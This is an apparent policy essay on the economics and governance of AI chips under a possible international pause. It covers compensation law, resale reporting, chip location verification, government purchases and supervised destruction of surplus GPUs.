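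This would hurt chipmakers more than many chip owners. A council led by the two countries could limit production to replacing old chips and some modest growth. The four hyperscalers' purchases from 2025 and 2026 are equivalent to about 18 million GPUs. If these lasted six years, replacing them would take about 3 million a year, about a quarter of the nearly 12 million that the 2026 spending could buy. Old chips would also lose value more slowly, because better ones would not arrive each year. An owner who mainly ran existing models might lose little, but a cluster built for training would lose its main purpose.

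*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes an international agency. Those in charge of AI hardware would report to it how much computing they had used, and it could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved. That would make chips harder to value, since a lender could not know how much computing the rules would let the chips do in the fourth year of a loan.

The proposals AI companies made in November 2026 are milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws that would slow the most advanced development and limit how far AI can speed up its own improvement. Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

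On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Limiting capability wouldn't limit computing, because OpenAI could stop at some level and still use as many chips as before to serve more customers.

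A short delay leaves little of the chips' value unused. Six weeks is about 2% of a six-year service life, and during a shortage a company can use the chips to serve customers instead. It has a strong incentive to, since leaving 100,000 H100s idle for six weeks would forgo about $276 million in rent at October's rates.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international deal. A total stop of five years would last longer than most chips now in service will.

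The effect of a pause on demand for chips depends on what companies may do during it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies spend all their computing on running models. This would change what the chips were used for without reducing demand for them generally. A company that had used half its chips for training could suddenly serve twice as many requests. In late 2026 customers would probably take much of that extra capacity, but in a weak market the price of AI services would fall. Chip owners would also have paid for fast networks that they no longer fully needed.

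### Who would be owed what

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take private property for public purposes. The Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation when it does, so owners would normally receive the market value of their chips. But the agreement lets most owners keep their chips, and owners are usually not compensated when a law only restricts how they use their property.

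Two precedents show how much compensation for government-ordered closures can vary. During the Second World War, the American government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would move to more urgent work. In 1958 the Supreme Court decided that the owners were owed no compensation, because the government had never taken over the mines. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion to four power companies over its exit from nuclear energy. One of them, the Swedish company Vattenfall, had also brought a claim under an investment treaty. Foreign owners of AI chips might bring similar claims.

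The table gives the likely position under American law, though particular contracts could change it.

| | Government takes the chips | Law restricts their use | Company pauses by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Receives market value | Usually receives nothing | Receives nothing |
| Lender | Has first claim on the owner's payment | Is still owed the loan | Is still owed the loan |
| Customer with a five-year contract | Probably stops paying | Probably still pays if legal work remains | Still pays |
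| Chipmaker | Receives nothing for lost future sales | Same | Same |

A company that pauses at a government's informal request would be in the last column. It would bear the whole cost itself, so it would have a reason to prefer a law that at least binds its competitors too.

The valuation date could matter more than any of these distinctions. At $25,000 each, a million H100s would cost a government $25 billion. After a collapse in AI demand, when demand from scientific work set the price, they might cost $2–7 billion. A government could not get the lower price by announcing a treaty and waiting for prices to fall, because American courts generally ignore changes in value that the government's own project has caused.

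### What permitted work would save

If owners can keep using their GPUs for some work, the GPUs retain more value, so a government that wanted to compensate the owners would owe less. The table applies the earlier illustrative values to GPUs that cost $100 billion. The last row assumes that running existing models preserves as much value as a change in AI work did in those examples.

| What the rule allows | Remaining value, $ billion | Loss to compensate, $ billion |
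|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Non-AI work, while many owners compete for it | 10 | 90 |
| Non-AI work, if prices hold up | 25 | 75 |
| Non-AI work and existing AI models | 70 | 30 |

After a general halt, allowing only non-AI work would probably cut the compensation bill by about 10%. Specialised chips with the same AI capacity would have cost $80 billion and kept $4–5 billion of their value, leaving a loss of about $75 billion. Compensating GPU owners would therefore be no cheaper, despite the GPUs' flexibility. Governments would save far more by letting owners run existing models than by letting them run simulations.

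It would also carry more risk. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than dangerous work by an existing one, such as AI research. They proposed leaving existing models running because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much. AI has improved a great deal since then, and they warned that waiting would make this kind of monitoring harder.

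Non-AI work makes checking harder because it gives an owner an innocent reason to keep thousands of chips busy. The draft agreement would let inspectors restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to separate AI from other work. If chips could use only FP64, an H100 or B200 would still be useful for simulation but nearly useless for training. But a B300 relies on its low-precision matrix units for FP64 work too, so it would lose most of its scientific value as well as its AI value.

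Some of the permitted work is also secret. El Capitan, for example, belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which is unlikely to let in Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but admit that other countries might see this as unfair.

A government could make the task easier by putting the non-AI work in a few places. On the earlier estimates, such work would fill only 11–21% of the fleet, even at prices that just covered running costs. Inspectors could watch those sites closely and check that the remaining chips were switched off. Checking that a chip is off takes much less skill than working out what a busy chip is doing. However, scientists would have to move their data and accept some delay.

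### Governments as owners of AI hardware

Public owners don't need rental income to repay a loan, so they can wait for demand to recover or use the chips for other work. Their options depend largely on which chips they bought.

| Site | Main chips | Use if AI demand fell |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | Simulation, as already planned |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | Simulation, with new users and software |
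| Discovery, US (planned) | AMD MI430Xs | Simulation |
| Solstice, US (planned) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Good for simulation only if they are B200s |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | About 100,000 AI chips each | Depends on the chips |
| New state-funded centres in China | Huawei's Ascend and other domestic chips | Mostly other AI work |

JUPITER and Isambard-AI use the same chip, which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation and has plenty of FP64 capacity. Britain built Isambard-AI mainly for AI research, but could give much of the machine to physicists and engineers if AI researchers no longer needed it. JUPITER is better placed because physicists and engineers already run their programs on it and its budget doesn't depend on AI.

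The planned European *gigafactories* carry more risk, because they are meant to train and run large AI models and private partners are supposed to share the cost. If demand fell before they opened, the partners might withdraw. But a site without chips would be better off than a finished one. Dongarra and colleagues point out that a large data centre can take only months to design and build, while a new power supply often takes much longer. A government could secure the power and the building first and order chips in stages. At the per-GPU price of a GB200 rack, 100,000 GPUs cost about $4.2 billion, but they would cost $0.4–1 billion if surplus ones later sold for 10–25% of that price.

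In late 2025 China told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. Huawei's Ascend chips are designed mainly for neural-network arithmetic, are poorly suited to FP64 simulation and depend on Huawei's software, so few buyers outside China would want them. If Chinese AI demand fell, these chips would be harder to redeploy than the Nvidia GPUs that already stood idle there in 2024 and 2025. The government might keep ordering them anyway, because it wants a chip industry that American export rules can't cut off. It might also try to block imports of cheap used GPUs, since they would compete with Huawei's chips.

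Government purchases of surplus chips could soften a fall in the market. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) describe a race in which countries build AI capacity because their rivals do. They compare it with air power, where a country that flies foreign aircraft remains dependent on whoever builds them. On this view, surplus American chips would give a smaller country more computing power without making it independent. The chips would also be a poor investment if the country wanted them for AI services and commercial demand for those services had gone.

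### Reporting resales and locating chips

The least burdensome policy would be to require sellers to report every large resale, including sales within one country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the resale of H100s closely, so that a later agreement would have records to start from. The paperwork looks manageable. The hyperscalers' 18 million GPUs would fill 2.25 million eight-GPU servers. If a fifth of those servers were resold in a year, in lots of 100, sellers would file 4,500 reports.

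A register would help even if smugglers lied or did not report at all, because investigators could ask the last honest seller where the chips went. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It would require 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer, which could be a heavy burden on a failing company that needed cash quickly.

Governments could also check where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make this possible for chips abroad. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the secret key that identifies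 the chip.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would apply to many used chips abroad but not to sales within the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to introduce the requirement and could choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who says the post is not deeply researched, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable audit. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

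Chip companies have called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that it could meet them. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100s.

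The commercial objection is stronger. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the concern that foreign buyers would turn away from American chips if the chips had to carry tracking features. Buyers have little choice during a shortage, but in a surplus they could pick older chips without tracking, or another country's chips. A government that wants location checks would therefore find them easier to introduce before demand falls.

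### Buying surplus chips

A government could buy surplus chips to supply its scientists and to keep the chips from unknown buyers. $1 billion would buy roughly 140,000–480,000 H100s at $2,100–7,100 each. That is at least three times as many accelerators as El Capitan has. Scher and colleagues suggest offering to buy chips, or giving owners cheap electricity if they move their chips to a monitored site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes similar incentives for universities and small companies.

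But running that many H100s in existing buildings would cost about $280–960 million a year, and scientists might not have enough work for them. Sellers would know more than officials about which chips were unreliable, and would want to sell those first. A promise to buy would also encourage companies to build too much, because they could expect the public to limit their losses. A government could reduce that danger by buying only after a default, by auction and at prices based on scientific use, because investors would then still lose most of their money.

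### Retiring chips under supervision

A government may benefit more if some chips are destroyed than if they are sold. Under the draft agreement, surplus and broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and nobody could resell the parts without permission. Otherwise, an owner could declare 1,000 chips broken, repair them and use them in secret. Governments would pay less for broken chips than for working ones.

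Destroying working chips would also lengthen the time a country needed to build superintelligence after abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues think it might take a decade or more if countries had dismantled both the chips and the factories. They still prefer monitoring the chips to destroying them, because existing AI models are useful. Destruction can't be undone if demand recovers or the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. A country that destroyed its chips alone would also lose computing power while its rivals kept theirs.

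Governments could also switch the chips off and seal them in a guarded store. This costs little and lets governments decide later what to do with them, though the chips would lose value each year if better ones kept coming out. A later government could also unseal them within days. Without an agreement, supervised destruction makes most sense for broken chips and for old ones that earn less than they cost to run.

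### Asking for FP64 or a mixed fleet

Governments that are still planning to buy can reduce the risk by requiring some FP64 capacity. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips could include 10,000 B200s, which would have a peak FP64 rate of 370,000 teraflops, about the same as Isambard-AI. The other 90,000 chips could be whatever gave the best AI performance for the money. If AI demand fell, scientists would have a large supercomputer, though most of the site would still be stranded.

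Such terms probably won't change what chipmakers design. Dongarra and colleagues write that scientific laboratories once influenced new hardware by ordering the earliest and largest machines, but can't do so now that AI companies buy so much more. A government would have to choose from the FP64 chips already on offer, and might pay more or get less AI computing from the same budget. The requirement is easy to justify for a national laboratory that has simulations to run, but a site with no scientific users nearby could be paying for flexibility that nobody would use.

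A mixed fleet would also be harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues would rather keep AI chips apart from other computers, but a government that wants to protect itself against falling AI demand has reason to put them together. The government could meet both aims by housing the FP64 chips in a separate hall with its own network and power meter. This would cost more to build, but inspectors could close the AI hall without stopping the simulations.
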